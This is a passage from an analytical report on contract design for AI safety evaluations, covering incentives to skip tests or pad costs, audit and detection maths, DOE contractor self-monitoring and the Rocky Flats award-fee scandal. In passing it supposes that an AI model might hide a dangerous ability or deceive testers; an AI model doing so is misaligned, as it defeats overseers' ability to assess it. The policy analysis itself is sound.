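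*Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Besser, 2025), another thesis from the school, concludes that reimbursement should remain the main form of contract for early weapons development, with incentives for honest cost estimates. Contractors have an interest in opposing fixed prices, but refusals like Boeing's leave the government with fewer bidders. A company that loses money on a fixed-price contract may try to recover some of it by skipping work the buyer cannot check.

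### Cost-cutting that harms quality

Hart and colleagues ask when a government should employ people itself and when it should hire a contractor. In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its cost. (This β is unrelated to the one in Laffont and Tirole's model.) The two sides cannot write either kind of effort into the contract in advance.

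Cost-cutting effort, e, is at the best level for society when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, meaning that the savings from one more unit of effort, minus the harm to quality, equal the cost of that effort. A private contractor does not bear the harm to quality, so it keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1 and cuts too much. It also does too little to improve quality, because it has to bargain with the government over payment for each improvement and receives only half the value. A public employee needs permission to make either change and therefore cuts less, but has even less reason than the contractor to look for quality improvements if the government can easily replace them.

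The model covers contractors who work for a set price. In it, the government cannot verify costs and so cannot share them. Hart and colleagues note that the model does not cover hospitals on cost-plus payment. It therefore supports a warning about contracts with a share ratio of 1, where the contractor bears all its costs, but not about cost reimbursement.

The model also assumes that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the money saved. Skipping a test that would have caught a dangerous AI system could do far more harm than the savings are worth. Society would then want no cost-cutting of that kind, but a fixed-price contractor would still profit from it.

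Hart and colleagues apply the model to private prisons. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still rated all three prisons highly and thought different reporting practices might explain some of the gap.

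A detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, is a clearer case. The company ESMOR won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded warehouses and gave them too little training. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence on quality in private prisons, so these cases illustrate the theory but don't show how often it holds.

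They are much less worried about private weapons production, because the government can set performance requirements and check whether a weapon meets them. Standard tests on a finished AI model are probably closer to the weapons case, since the buyer can specify the tests and rerun a few of them. An open-ended search for deception is closer to the prison case.

### Padding and tests that find nothing

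A contractor that bears none of its costs has little reason to avoid waste. Padding means adding unnecessary costs to collect more reimbursement. With a fixed fee, padding does not increase the profit on the current contract, but it can keep a team employed between projects or pay for equipment the contractor wants. It can also make the next job look more expensive. The fixed fee for research is capped at 15 per cent of the estimated cost, so every $20 million of padding in the next estimate would raise the cap by $3 million.

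Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, show why a sensible buyer may tolerate some cost padding. In their model, high-cost firms pad more than low-cost firms. The regulator could restrict padding, but it would then have to pay larger information rents to the low-cost firms. When auditing total costs is expensive, the best arrangement gives the low-cost firms a fixed price, under which they do not pad, and allows the others some padding.

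Padding in safety work can be hard to recognise because it may look like diligence. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million left in its budget. It could translate an existing set of questions into twenty languages and rerun them, or spend months trying to draw out an ability the model might be hiding. The buyer would probably reimburse either. The translated test has a predictable cost and end date, and it produces a thick report. The harder search may find nothing, or it may find something that delays the project and annoys the client.

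When a contract reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee, the evaluator earns the same profit from a useful test as from a pointless one, so its choice depends on convenience, staff preferences and the client's mood. The amount a reimbursed contractor spends on safety is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model is. A fixed price would discourage the pointless test, but it would discourage the useful one just as much if the buyer could not tell them apart.

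### Charging commercial costs to the government

A contractor with other customers can also profit from reimbursement by charging the government for computing and staff that serve its commercial models as well.

Suppose an AI laboratory runs a computing cluster that costs $100 million a year. Government safety work uses 20 per cent of the computing time, so its fair share is $20 million. If the laboratory records 30 per cent instead, the government reimburses $30 million. The company's fixed fee stays the same, but the company gains $10 million because its commercial business pays less of the cluster's cost.

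Cost sharing reduces the company's gain from moving commercial costs onto the contract, because the extra charge looks like an overrun and lowers the fee. If the company bears a share s of any overrun, it gains (1 − s) × x by moving x dollars. Under a fixed price it gains nothing, since the government pays the same amount however the company divides its costs.

| Contract | Gain from dropping a $10m test | Gain from shifting $10m of commercial cost |
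|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $0m | $10m |
| Incentive fee, 20% share | $2m | $8m |
| Fixed price | $10m | $0m |

When a buyer raises the share ratio to prevent cost shifting, skipping a test becomes more profitable for the contractor. Lowering the ratio makes skipping tests less profitable but encourages cost shifting, and no ratio removes both temptations.

A laboratory can shift costs to the government without falsifying a timesheet. A researcher may build a monitoring tool for the government and later install it in the company's chatbot. The same base model may serve both a government project and a commercial product. A laboratory may reserve chips for a government test that starts a month late, leaving an idle month to be paid for. The laboratory could defend several ways of calculating the contract's fair share of such costs, such as by hours, number of chips or expected benefit, and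 it has a reason to prefer whichever method charges the government most.

Cost shifting can also reduce safety directly. Every dollar of commercial computing that the laboratory charges to the contract leaves a dollar less of the estimated cost for safety work. If the contract reaches its ceiling as a result, the buyer has to find more money or accept fewer tests.

This risk is inferred from the payment formula, not from evidence of how AI companies have behaved. The 2025 defence agreements pay fixed amounts, so the companies cannot increase their payments by assigning more costs to the government work. The temptation to do so would be much stronger if a commercial developer trained models for the government under full reimbursement while using the same staff and computing resources for its own products.

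### Does reimbursement itself make work unsafe?

One criticism of reimbursement is that it can weaken a contractor's reason to be careful. If a skipped test leads to a failure, the buyer may have to pay for the repair, whereas a fixed-price contractor would pay for it if the contract made the contractor responsible.

Suppose the $10 million test has a 10 per cent chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cost $150 million to fix. The expected repair bill is $15 million, which is $5 million more than the test costs. A fixed-price contractor that has to pay for repairs therefore gains $5 million on average by running the test. A contractor with a 20 per cent share gains $1 million on average. A contractor on a fixed fee gains nothing, provided the repairs count as allowable costs.

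Whether reimbursement helps or hurts safety depends largely on who bears the loss from a failure. The builder of a faulty engine may have to replace it at its own expense. An evaluator that misses a danger in somebody else's model usually has nothing to repair, and the harm may fall on people outside the contract. In that case, a fixed price gives the evaluator a reason to spend less on looking for the danger and no matching reason to find it. The broad claim that reimbursement makes work unsafe is therefore wrong for much of AI evaluation, at least in theory.

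The evidence that reimbursement makes work expensive is better. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, estimated how managers in French urban transport responded to different contracts. Cost-plus contracts produced lower overall welfare than any of the "second-best" contracts, which are the best available to a regulator that cannot see everything the firm does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes the loss to too little effort to reduce costs. But we can infer little from this finding about accidents, and even less about whether an evaluator would look hard for a dangerous ability.

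Simply comparing accident rates under the two kinds of contract would also be misleading. American agencies are supposed to reserve reimbursement for uncertain work, which is often more dangerous, so reimbursed projects could have more accidents even if the contract had no effect on safety. The academy describes a similar problem in studies of cost. Efficient firms tend to choose high-powered contracts, so a careless researcher may credit the contract with savings the firm would have made anyway.

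### Reputation, renewal and professional norms

In the $200 million example, the contractor does one job and cares only about its profit. Most contractors hope for another job, and some care about the work itself.

Taylor and Wiggins (1997) contrast two ways of buying manufactured parts. In what they call the American style, the buyer orders a large lot from the lowest bidder, pays little attention to past or future dealings, and may inspect the goods and reject them. In the Japanese style, the buyer orders small lots from the same supplier for years, often without inspecting them, and the supplier may not be the cheapest. That supplier has a reason to maintain quality if the future business is profitable enough to be worth keeping.

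Reputation helps protect the quality of manufactured parts because a bad part often jams a machine or breaks in use. An AI model with a hidden danger may work perfectly for years, so the evaluator that missed it can keep its reputation and the money it saved. Long-term relationships are therefore a weaker safeguard in AI evaluation than in manufacturing.

Renewal can also reward the wrong behaviour. An agency that badly wants a project to succeed may prefer an evaluator that raises few difficulties, and the evaluator may realise this. Renewal can weaken the incentive to cut costs too, a problem Laffont and Tirole (1988) examine by extending their model to repeated contracts. If a contractor does a $200 million job for $180 million, the buyer may set the next target at $180 million. A contractor that expects this has a reason to keep its costs up, even under a contract designed to reward savings.

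Professional norms probably matter most when the buyer reimburses costs and pays a fixed fee. The contractor then loses nothing by running a $10 million safety test, so even a mild wish to do the job properly is enough to get it done. Under a fixed price, that wish has to outweigh $10 million of profit. If the buyer reimburses costs but offers a $4 million award for punctual delivery, and the test would cause a delay, the wish has to outweigh the $4 million.

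*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Bureaucratic Firms* models a provider that values its output for its own sake as well as for profit. This provider produces more than one that values only profit under all three payment systems in the model, including full reimbursement. It is also less inclined to exaggerate its costs, so the buyer can reimburse a smaller fraction of them. At an AI laboratory, people might value thorough safety testing, but they might instead value delivering a more capable model sooner.

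## What does it cost to check the work, and can contractors check themselves?

Suppose again that a contractor has $10 million to search a finished model for dangerous abilities, and would collect a $4 million award for punctual delivery if it skipped the search and submitted a plausible report. Whether it skips the search depends partly on its chance of getting caught. The buyer can audit what the contractor spent, inspect how it searched, or have somebody repeat the tests. These checks differ widely in price and in what they can detect.

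### Audits, inspections and repeated tests

A cost audit compares the contractor's bill with its timesheets, payroll, invoices and computing records. An auditor might find that a researcher charged the government for a week spent on another client, or that the bill included commercial computing. If the contractor charged for a search that never took place, the absence of any computing costs could reveal it. But a cost audit can't detect a danger that the contractor missed.

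To judge the search itself, someone has to read the test plan, prompts, logs of what the model did and analysis of the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the US government to do more AI testing, explains why this takes specialists. A model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and guides it through long tasks, so testers have to try many set-ups to find the best it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. An inspector who knows this work could notice that an evaluator tried a single set-up, or treated a model's refusal as proof that it lacked an ability, but would be relying on records that the contractor made.

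A second team can check a contractor's results independently by running the same tests on the same model. Comparing the results can expose invented data and honest mistakes. Models often give different answers to the same question, so the two sides need to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. Repeating a weak test will probably give the same reassuring result. To find a danger the contractor missed, the second team has to design its own search, and may overlook the same things.

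| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost audit | False timesheets, commercial costs on the government's bill | A careless search with honest accounts | Accountants and the contractor's books |
| Inspection of methods | Poor set-ups, too few attempts, misread results | Invented records | Specialists and complete test logs |
| Repeat of the same tests | Invented or mistaken results | Any danger the tests were too weak to find | Specialists, computing, the test software and the same model |
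| New search by a second team | Dangers the first team missed | Dangers both teams miss | The same resources, plus time to design new tests |

### What a repeat requires

The second team first needs access to the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed and the same tools attached. The developer may have changed or withdrawn that version by the time anyone wants to check. IFP reports that even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

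The largest cost is probably people. IFP estimates that a technical post in the US government costs about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary and associated costs. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 10 per cent of that total for outside contractors and 8 per cent for computing. On those assumptions, one specialist's work costs about $454,000 a year. Four people repeating a test for three months would cost the same, and only about $31,000 of that would go on computing.

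The computing figure is the least certain part of this estimate. The 8 per cent is an allowance for a whole testing centre, including staff who write standards and run few tests. A search in which an expensive model works for hours on each of thousands of tasks could need far more computing.

The search's $10 million budget pays for about 22 years of specialist work at $454,000 a year. A second team could save most of the design time by rerunning the same tests, but if it designed its own search, it would save much less and might need a budget close to the original.

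### Who in government could do the checking?

In the United States the obvious body is CAISI, the testing centre at the Department of Commerce, which by autumn 2026 had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. A second search on the scale of the first would use up its whole annual budget. Its more than 40 earlier evaluations must have cost far less.

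IFP arrives at a slightly higher budget of $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan from another federal fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it:

- Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations would take $13.7 million, enough for about 39 technical posts at $350,000 each.
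- Developing evaluations and standards would take $24.6 million, or about 70 posts.
- Bringing AI experts into government would take $3.5 million.
- Sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments would take $10.2 million.
- Computing, outside contractors, managers and support staff would account for most of the rest.

IFP based these figures partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which have an interest in larger testing budgets, but other estimates are close. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, roughly enough to pay for IFP's basic version.

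CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. In October an official there confirmed plans to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, and blamed problems coordinating with the Department of Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think the change could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

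CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a 26 June letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received an order to stop. If the government publishes nothing, outside researchers cannot repeat its tests or point out their mistakes, though secrecy may be sensible for a test that shows how to attack a power grid.

Agencies that buy AI for their own use have even less expertise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies have long had difficulty monitoring suppliers' performance, and a model's performance can also get worse over time. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which testing requirements had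 worked, but all four agreed to start doing so.

### When concealment does not pay

The buyer does not have to catch every skipped test. It only has to make skipping a bad bet. Let g be what the contractor gains by concealing the omission, p the chance that the buyer detects it, and L everything the contractor loses if that happens, including any money it has to hand back. On average the contractor loses p × L, so concealment does not pay if

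p × L ≥ g

Under a fixed fee with a $4 million award for punctual delivery, g is $4 million. If the contractor would lose its entire $12 million fee, p has to be at least one third. If it would lose only $5 million, p has to be at least 80 per cent. A loss of $3 million cannot deter it, because even a contractor certain to get caught would come out $1 million ahead. Taking back just the $4 million award deters it only if detection is certain.

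A contractor that pays part of its own costs gains more by skipping the test than one that is fully reimbursed, so the buyer needs a better chance of catching it or a larger penalty.

| Contract | Gain from skipping the test | p needed if L is $12m | p needed if L is $5m | p needed if L is $3m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $4m | 33% | 80% | Cannot deter |
| Incentive fee, 20% share | $6m | 50% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
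| Fixed price | $14m | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

In this example, a buyer that pays a fixed price has to threaten a loss of at least $14 million for checking to work at all. A buyer that reimburses costs can use a smaller penalty or repeat fewer tests, but it needs more cost audits, because shifting commercial costs onto the contract is most profitable under full reimbursement.

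Monitoring costs more when the contractor has a smaller fee at risk. Suppose the search consists of 100 tests costing $100,000 each, and the contractor can deliver on time only by inventing the results of ten of them. Suppose also that the buyer repeats tests chosen at random, and that a repeat always exposes an invented result. Repeating four tests gives the buyer a 35 per cent chance of catching at least one invented result, which is just enough to deter cheating if the contractor would lose $12 million. If it would lose only $5 million, the buyer needs a chance above 80 per cent and has to repeat 15 tests, which raises the cost of checking from $400,000 to $1.5 million.

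Real repeats are less reliable than that. A half-hearted search contains no invented result to catch, and an evaluator can say it used its best judgement. For that kind of failure, p may stay low however much the buyer spends.

Raising L can make up for a low p only to a limited extent. A small non-profit evaluator may not have $12 million to lose. Because models behave differently from one run to the next, the buyer will sometimes accuse an honest evaluator, and careful organisations may refuse to bid if one false accusation could ruin them. The threat of losing future contracts raises L without a contract clause, but an agency with only two or three qualified evaluators may be unwilling to carry it out.

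### Asking contractors to monitor themselves

Buyers that lack inspectors often ask contractors to find their own failures. The US Department of Energy has long done this at its nuclear sites. Its Office of Environmental Management is cleaning up 15 sites contaminated by nuclear weapons production and research. The office spends about 95 per cent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts, and contractors employ more than 25,000 people on the work.

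The department expects certain contractors to run a contractor assurance system. The contractor inspects its own work, enters each problem (an "issue") in a database, grades its seriousness, corrects it and closes the entry. It must also report problems to the department promptly and measure its own performance. Each site's field office is supposed to use this information to decide where to send its own inspectors, and headquarters oversees the field offices.

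This division of labour is becoming harder to avoid. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the office's federal staff fell from 1,272 to 856 in two years, leaving vacant 45 per cent of the posts it says it needs. It had 19 nuclear engineers and 23 unfilled nuclear engineering posts. Officials told GAO that they therefore expect to rely more on contractors' own systems.

There is a good case for self-reporting, because the people doing the work often notice a problem long before a visiting inspector could. In an assessment of nine contractors at high-hazard nuclear facilities between 2019 and 2023, the Department of Energy (2024) found that each recorded between 1,000 and 2,100 issues a year and discovered about 80 per cent or more of them itself. A contractor at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, rewarded employees for a "Good Catch" and required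 managers to contact them within seven days if they asked. Its ordinary workers reported more problems than those at other sites.

However, the 80 per cent is a share of recorded problems only, and nobody knows how many went unrecorded. At one site, workers could not enter an issue without first taking several days of training. Three contractors gave ordinary workers little or no training or written guidance on how to report, and those workers found fewer than 5 per cent of the issues. A typical commercial nuclear power station, with 600 to 1,000 staff, records about 12,000 issues a year because it includes issues as minor as a handwritten correction to a work instruction. A low count can therefore mean that a site is safe or that its workers aren't reporting problems.

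Contractors also do not always deal properly with the problems they find. The department's assessors reviewed 3,898 issues and judged that the contractors had managed about 25 per cent of them inadequately. These tended to be the more complex problems and the near misses, where mistakes matter most. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches of requirements as optional suggestions, and in many cases acted late or not at all. Eight of the nine contractors had established the causes of no more than 23 per cent of their issues.

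One contractor had a near miss in which a falling object could have killed someone. It rated the event as less serious than its own procedures required, so it investigated the cause less rigorously. Falling objects almost killed people twice more in the next three months. The assessors thought a correct rating and a prompt investigation could have prevented both incidents.

### GAO's 2026 report on three cleanup contracts

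GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) is the best recent evidence on whether the Department of Energy holds contractors accountable for monitoring themselves. GAO chose three cost-reimbursement contracts that offer extra fees for good performance. They cover cleanup at Hanford (about $10 billion), Idaho National Laboratory (about $6.4 billion) and Los Alamos (about $2.1 billion). GAO reviewed contracts, assessments and performance evaluations, mostly from 2022 to 2024, interviewed officials and contractors, and visited Idaho. The three contracts are not a representative sample. GAO also did not compare them with fixed-price contracts, so we cannot tell from the report whether reimbursement caused the problems GAO found.

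The field offices at Hanford and Idaho declared their contractors' systems effective, while the Los Alamos office reached no conclusion. None of the three defined "effective" or gave criteria for it, and GAO could not determine how Hanford and Idaho had reached their conclusions.

At Hanford, the contractor reviewed a sample of 33 issues from the two most serious categories and found that staff had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them. The contractor recorded this embarrassing result itself, which is some support for self-monitoring, but for up to two years the database had contained closed entries that should have stayed open.

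At Idaho, the contractor reported 15 radiological events over eight months that put workers at risk of overexposure. Most happened during routine work and involved mistakes such as entering a controlled area without a dosimeter, the badge that measures radiation dose. An Idaho official told GAO that you could call the system effective because it identified the trend, or ineffective because the same kind of event had to happen 15 times first. Both views are defensible when "effective" has no definition.

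Managers at Los Alamos had pressed staff to grade issues as less serious, according to a review that the contractor itself commissioned in 2023. Staff were also reluctant to record issues at all. That year the contractor discovered that workers at three nuclear facilities were not properly qualified for some tasks, including handling nuclear materials. Work stopped, and waste disposal and cleanup fell 90 days behind.

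AI evaluators could use a similar system to catch breaches of their own rules, such as testing the wrong version of a model or counting a crashed run as a pass. These breaches are like the missing dosimeters. But an ability that nobody looked for would never enter the database. Self-monitoring therefore seems likely to work less well for the central question in AI safety testing than at nuclear sites, where written rules cover many of the hazards.

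### Reports that headquarters did not use

Headquarters tracked 64 issues across all the cleanup sites in 2024 and 2025. One Hanford contractor logged 2,734 issues in fiscal year 2024 and 1,908 in fiscal year 2025.

| Who kept the list | What it covered | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| One Hanford contractor | Its own work, fiscal years 2024 and 2025 | 4,642 |
| Hanford field office | The same contractor, same years | 666 |
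| Headquarters | All sites, 2024 and 2025 | 64 |

Some of this gap is reasonable, since headquarters does not need to hear about every missing signature. But headquarters officials could not explain how they had chosen the 64. None came from Idaho, and the officials did not know about the 15 radiological events there, although the contractor had reported them and the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report to headquarters.

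Headquarters would have struggled to compare sites even if it had collected every contractor's data. At Idaho, for example, the contractor graded issues on a five-level scale, while the field office used three levels. Hanford's field office introduced common definitions for its contractors in 2022, which let it compare them and spot trends. Headquarters had also not carried out its planned assessments of field offices since 2020.

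### What a contractor loses for poor self-monitoring

The department withheld some of the fee at Idaho and Los Alamos between 2022 and 2024, but GAO found no evidence in the records that poor self-monitoring was a reason. At Hanford the department relied on performance ratings instead, and neither its contracting officer nor the contractor could recall a rating being lowered for poor self-monitoring. The 2023 fee records for Los Alamos include praise for staff taking a greater part in the assurance system, although the contractor's own review that year criticised managers for failing to embrace it.

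The fees at stake were small compared with the contracts. At Idaho, self-monitoring was only one of several factors in fees worth between $1 million and $5.2 million a year, on a contract that averaged about $430 million a year. At Los Alamos, the management part of the fee was worth about $278,000 in 2022, on a contract that received about $219 million a year.

The fee gave the Los Alamos contractor little reason to be candid. If hiding a problem had saved it more than $278,000, losing that whole category of the fee could not have deterred it, even if it was certain to be caught. The contractor did have other things to lose, including its reputation, future contracts and the 90 days of work that stopped in 2023.

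Making the fee larger would not be enough if the buyer penalised contractors for reporting problems. It makes more sense to penalise them for hiding problems. Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favourable figures and may filter out the rest. If the buyer cuts the fee whenever a contractor reports a serious problem, the contractor gains more by hiding it. In the $10 million search, a $2 million deduction for reporting a dangerous ability would raise the gain from concealment from $4 million to $6 million. With $12 million at stake, the buyer would then have to detect half of all concealment to deter it, instead of a third.

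A contractor that is paid more for doing more inspections may do many shallow ones. One cleanup contractor, with its field office's approval, did fewer inspections to improve their quality.

GAO recommended that the department define an effective assurance system and set measurable criteria for it, decide how headquarters will use the information, carry out its planned assessments of field offices, and write clear expectations and consequences into contracts. The department agreed to all four. On contracts, it promised to review its options on expectations and consequences and to identify "any appropriate changes", which does not commit it to putting more of the fee at risk. After the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, criticised its oversight in 2022, the department had also agreed that it needed better criteria. In January 2026, headquarters officials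 told GAO they knew of no concrete steps to develop them.

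## What happened when nuclear weapons plants were run at cost with little oversight?

The Department of Energy inherited its contracts, and its difficulty in supervising them, from the Manhattan Project. During the Second World War, the government needed companies and universities to build and run plants for a weapon that nobody had made before, in secret, at great speed and at extreme risk. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1996), it agreed, with few exceptions, to reimburse all their costs and fully indemnify them against liability arising from the project. It also relaxed the usual requirement for competitive bids (GAO, 1994).

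A contractor on those terms could hardly lose money through waste or an accident. That was probably reasonable in wartime, when a delay could have done more harm than either. But the Atomic Energy Commission kept the same terms when it took over the plants after the war, and so did the Department of Energy after it. Officials called their approach "least interference". GAO describes it as an undocumented policy of "blind faith" in contractors, under which the department paid nearly every cost and often did not know what its contractors were doing. In fiscal year 1995, management and operating contracts, which developed directly from the wartime agreements, still made up $14.3 billion of the department's $17.5 billion in contract spending.

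### The Commission's defence

James Ramey, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, defended the system around 1964, when President Johnson wanted agencies to replace reimbursement with fixed prices and incentive fees. In *Economy in Government Contracting*, he compared an operating contractor to a manager who answers to a board of directors. The Commission decided what to produce, and the contractor decided how.

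He thought a fixed price would not work because the government might change its production targets at any time. He also doubted incentive fees. They depend on an accurate cost target, and he wondered why two sides that could agree on one would not agree on a fixed price instead. A contractor running a government-owned plant could also come in under its cost target by neglecting maintenance.

Ramey conceded that a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract gives no profit motive to reduce costs. But he pointed out that it also gives "no incentive to cut corners on safety", as with the $10 million safety test.

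Ramey describes the Commission as an active buyer. It had field offices at the plants and staff in daily contact with contractors, and it approved salaries above $25,000 and most subcontracts above $10,000. It also compared the costs of plants making similar products. Ramey believed that rivalry between contractors had helped lower costs even without a profit motive. He was defending his own agency, though, and most of the controls he lists concern money. Only about 7,000 of the more than 135,000 people in the programme worked for the Commission.

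His argument about safety also requires that the fee not reward something that competes with safety and that the buyer be willing to pay for safety measures, but neither condition was met at Rocky Flats.

### High scores at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, near Denver, opened in 1952 and made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. By the 1980s Rockwell International was running it on a cost-plus-award-fee contract. The Department of Energy rated the company every six months, and the rating determined most of its award fee. GAO's *DOE'S award fees at Rocky Flats do not adequately reflect ES and H problems* found that Rockwell received about $26.8 million in award fees in fiscal years 1986 to 1988, 84 per cent of the amount available.

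GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) reports that teams led by the department's headquarters staff had recorded 230 safety recommendations and concerns at the plant since June 1986, often repeating the same one in building after building. By October 1988 Rockwell considered 67 of them closed, but the department had closed none. At some points the groundwater contained solvents at up to 1,000 times the drinking-water standard, although officials had no evidence that the contamination had left the site.

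On 29 September 1988, three people, including the safety representative from the department's headquarters, walked through a contaminated area of Building 771 without respirators, because waste drums and a tool box apparently hid the warning sign. Eight days later, the department ordered the building shut down. The department rated Rockwell "excellent" for the six-month period that ended the day after the incident.

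The scores appear in GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989), which uses the department's figures without verifying them.

| Rating period at Rocky Flats | Overall | Safety and health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1987, first half | 91.3 | 87 | 94 |
| Fiscal 1987, second half | 92.1 | 87 | 87 |
| Fiscal 1988, first half | 90.8 | 80 | 94 |
| Fiscal 1988, second half | 91.3 | 81 | Included in safety |

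Safety and environment together counted for 20 to 30 per cent of the overall score in 1988. Rockwell scored 81 on them in the second half of that year, so it must have averaged between 94 and 96 on everything else to reach its overall score of 91.3. If the department had cut the safety score by another 20 points, the overall score would have dropped by only 4 to 6 points.

The department gave safety a low weight and also scored it generously. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) found that officials had played down significant problems through "questionable classifications and omissions". A serious failure that an official classes as minor, or leaves out, has little or no effect on the score. The department had no specific criteria for how much a failure should count, so Rockwell could not tell what one would cost it. Headquarters did not have to review the result. Some of the money came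 from additional awards outside the six-monthly ratings, and GAO recommended that any award for a specific objective not conflict with safety.

Rockwell saved itself no money by neglecting safety, but it could earn millions by meeting production goals. The contractor in the earlier example has a similar incentive when it skips a test to collect an award for on-time delivery. An agency that paid a company to train a frontier model could easily repeat the mistake by tying the fee to delivery dates and benchmark scores.

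### The raid and the prosecution

On 6 June 1989, agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. A grand jury then spent two and a half years examining evidence of environmental crimes. In its report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused Rockwell, its successor and the department of illegally storing, treating and disposing of hazardous and radioactive waste.

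The grand jurors described very weak oversight by the department. Of about 55 federal employees at the plant in late 1985, two worked on environmental and safety matters, both part-time. The department took its environmental information from Rockwell without checking it, and often sent regulators and journalists letters that Rockwell had drafted. In his first week, a new federal plant manager signed a long waste permit application without reading it. The department also refused nearly all requests by state and federal environmental regulators to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction.

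These are allegations, and the people accused never got to answer them at trial. At least one seems wrong as stated. Special Grand Jury 89-2 reported that the department had left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's bonuses between 1985 and 1989, but the department's figures include environmental scores for 1987 and 1988. The grand jury also did not try to establish whether the crimes had endangered anybody's health.

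The grand jurors approved indictments of companies and individuals, but prosecutors settled with Rockwell instead and charged no individuals. In March 1992 the company pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous-waste and clean-water law and agreed to pay a fine of $18.5 million, about $8 million less than the award fees it had received in three years.

### The other plants

GAO collected the same figures for five other sites: Pantex in Texas, Y-12 in Tennessee, the Feed Materials Production Center in Ohio, the West Valley project in New York, and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a weapons-waste repository in New Mexico.

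| Site | Share of available award fee, 1987 | Share, 1988 | Weight of safety and environment, 1987 | Weight, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed Materials Production Center | 46.5% | 63.7% | 50% | 35% |
| Pantex | 80.0% | 89.0% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Rocky Flats | 81.5% | 79.7% | 25–30% | 20–30% |
| West Valley | 70.7% | 77.0% | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | 70.9% | 84.6% | 0–15% | 10–15% |
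| Y-12 | 79.1% | 77.5% | 25% | 25% |

Rocky Flats was not unusual in paying its contractor well or in giving safety a modest weight. At Pantex, safety counted for even less, and the contractor earned a larger share of the fee in 1988. Safety and environment counted for the most at the Feed Materials Production Center, where the contractor earned the smallest share. In early 1987 that contractor's score of 70 on the environment lowered its overall rating to "marginal", but it still collected $1.4 million over the year. This is some evidence that contractors lose more of their fee for bad performance when safety and environment are weighted heavily, although one plant can't establish it.

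The adjectives attached to the scores meant little because similar scores received different ones. At Y-12, a safety score of 85 was "satisfactory" while an environmental score of 86 was "excellent". At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 85 was "good". An official in Washington who saw only the adjectives would have misjudged how the sites compared.

### A new contractor and a better rating

The department responded to the scandal by changing how it scored contractors. According to Rezendes (1990), *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, testimony by a GAO director, the main changes were that safety, health and the environment had to make up at least 51 per cent of the evaluation and that headquarters had to agree to every award. Congress passed a law, *50 USC 2782*, that bars the department from paying a bonus at a nuclear defence site without considering the contractor's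 compliance with safety and environmental rules. Congress also ordered an investigation of Rockwell's production bonuses from 1981 to 1988.

The engineering company EG&G took over Rocky Flats in January 1990. It worked for a fixed fee until April 1991, when the department put it on an award fee. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) examined the first rating under the new rules, which covered three months.

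A board of federal officials scored EG&G in ten areas, with more than half of the weight on safety and the environment. It found 29 significant deficiencies and recommended a rating of "satisfactory", which would have brought no award fee. The manager of the department's Rocky Flats office, who had the final decision, raised the score by ten points to "good", even though the department defined a "good" contractor as one with no significant deficiencies. EG&G received $1,733,300.

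The manager did not dispute the board's findings. He argued that the board had judged EG&G by absolute standards that no contractor could have met so soon after taking over a plant in that state, and had given it too little credit for progress. This is a fair point, since a company that can't earn anything has little reason to try. But some of the achievements he cited contradicted the board's findings. For example, he praised an emerging safety culture, although the board had found that EG&G's efforts to create one were not effective enough. He also counted the plant's better public image in the company's favour.

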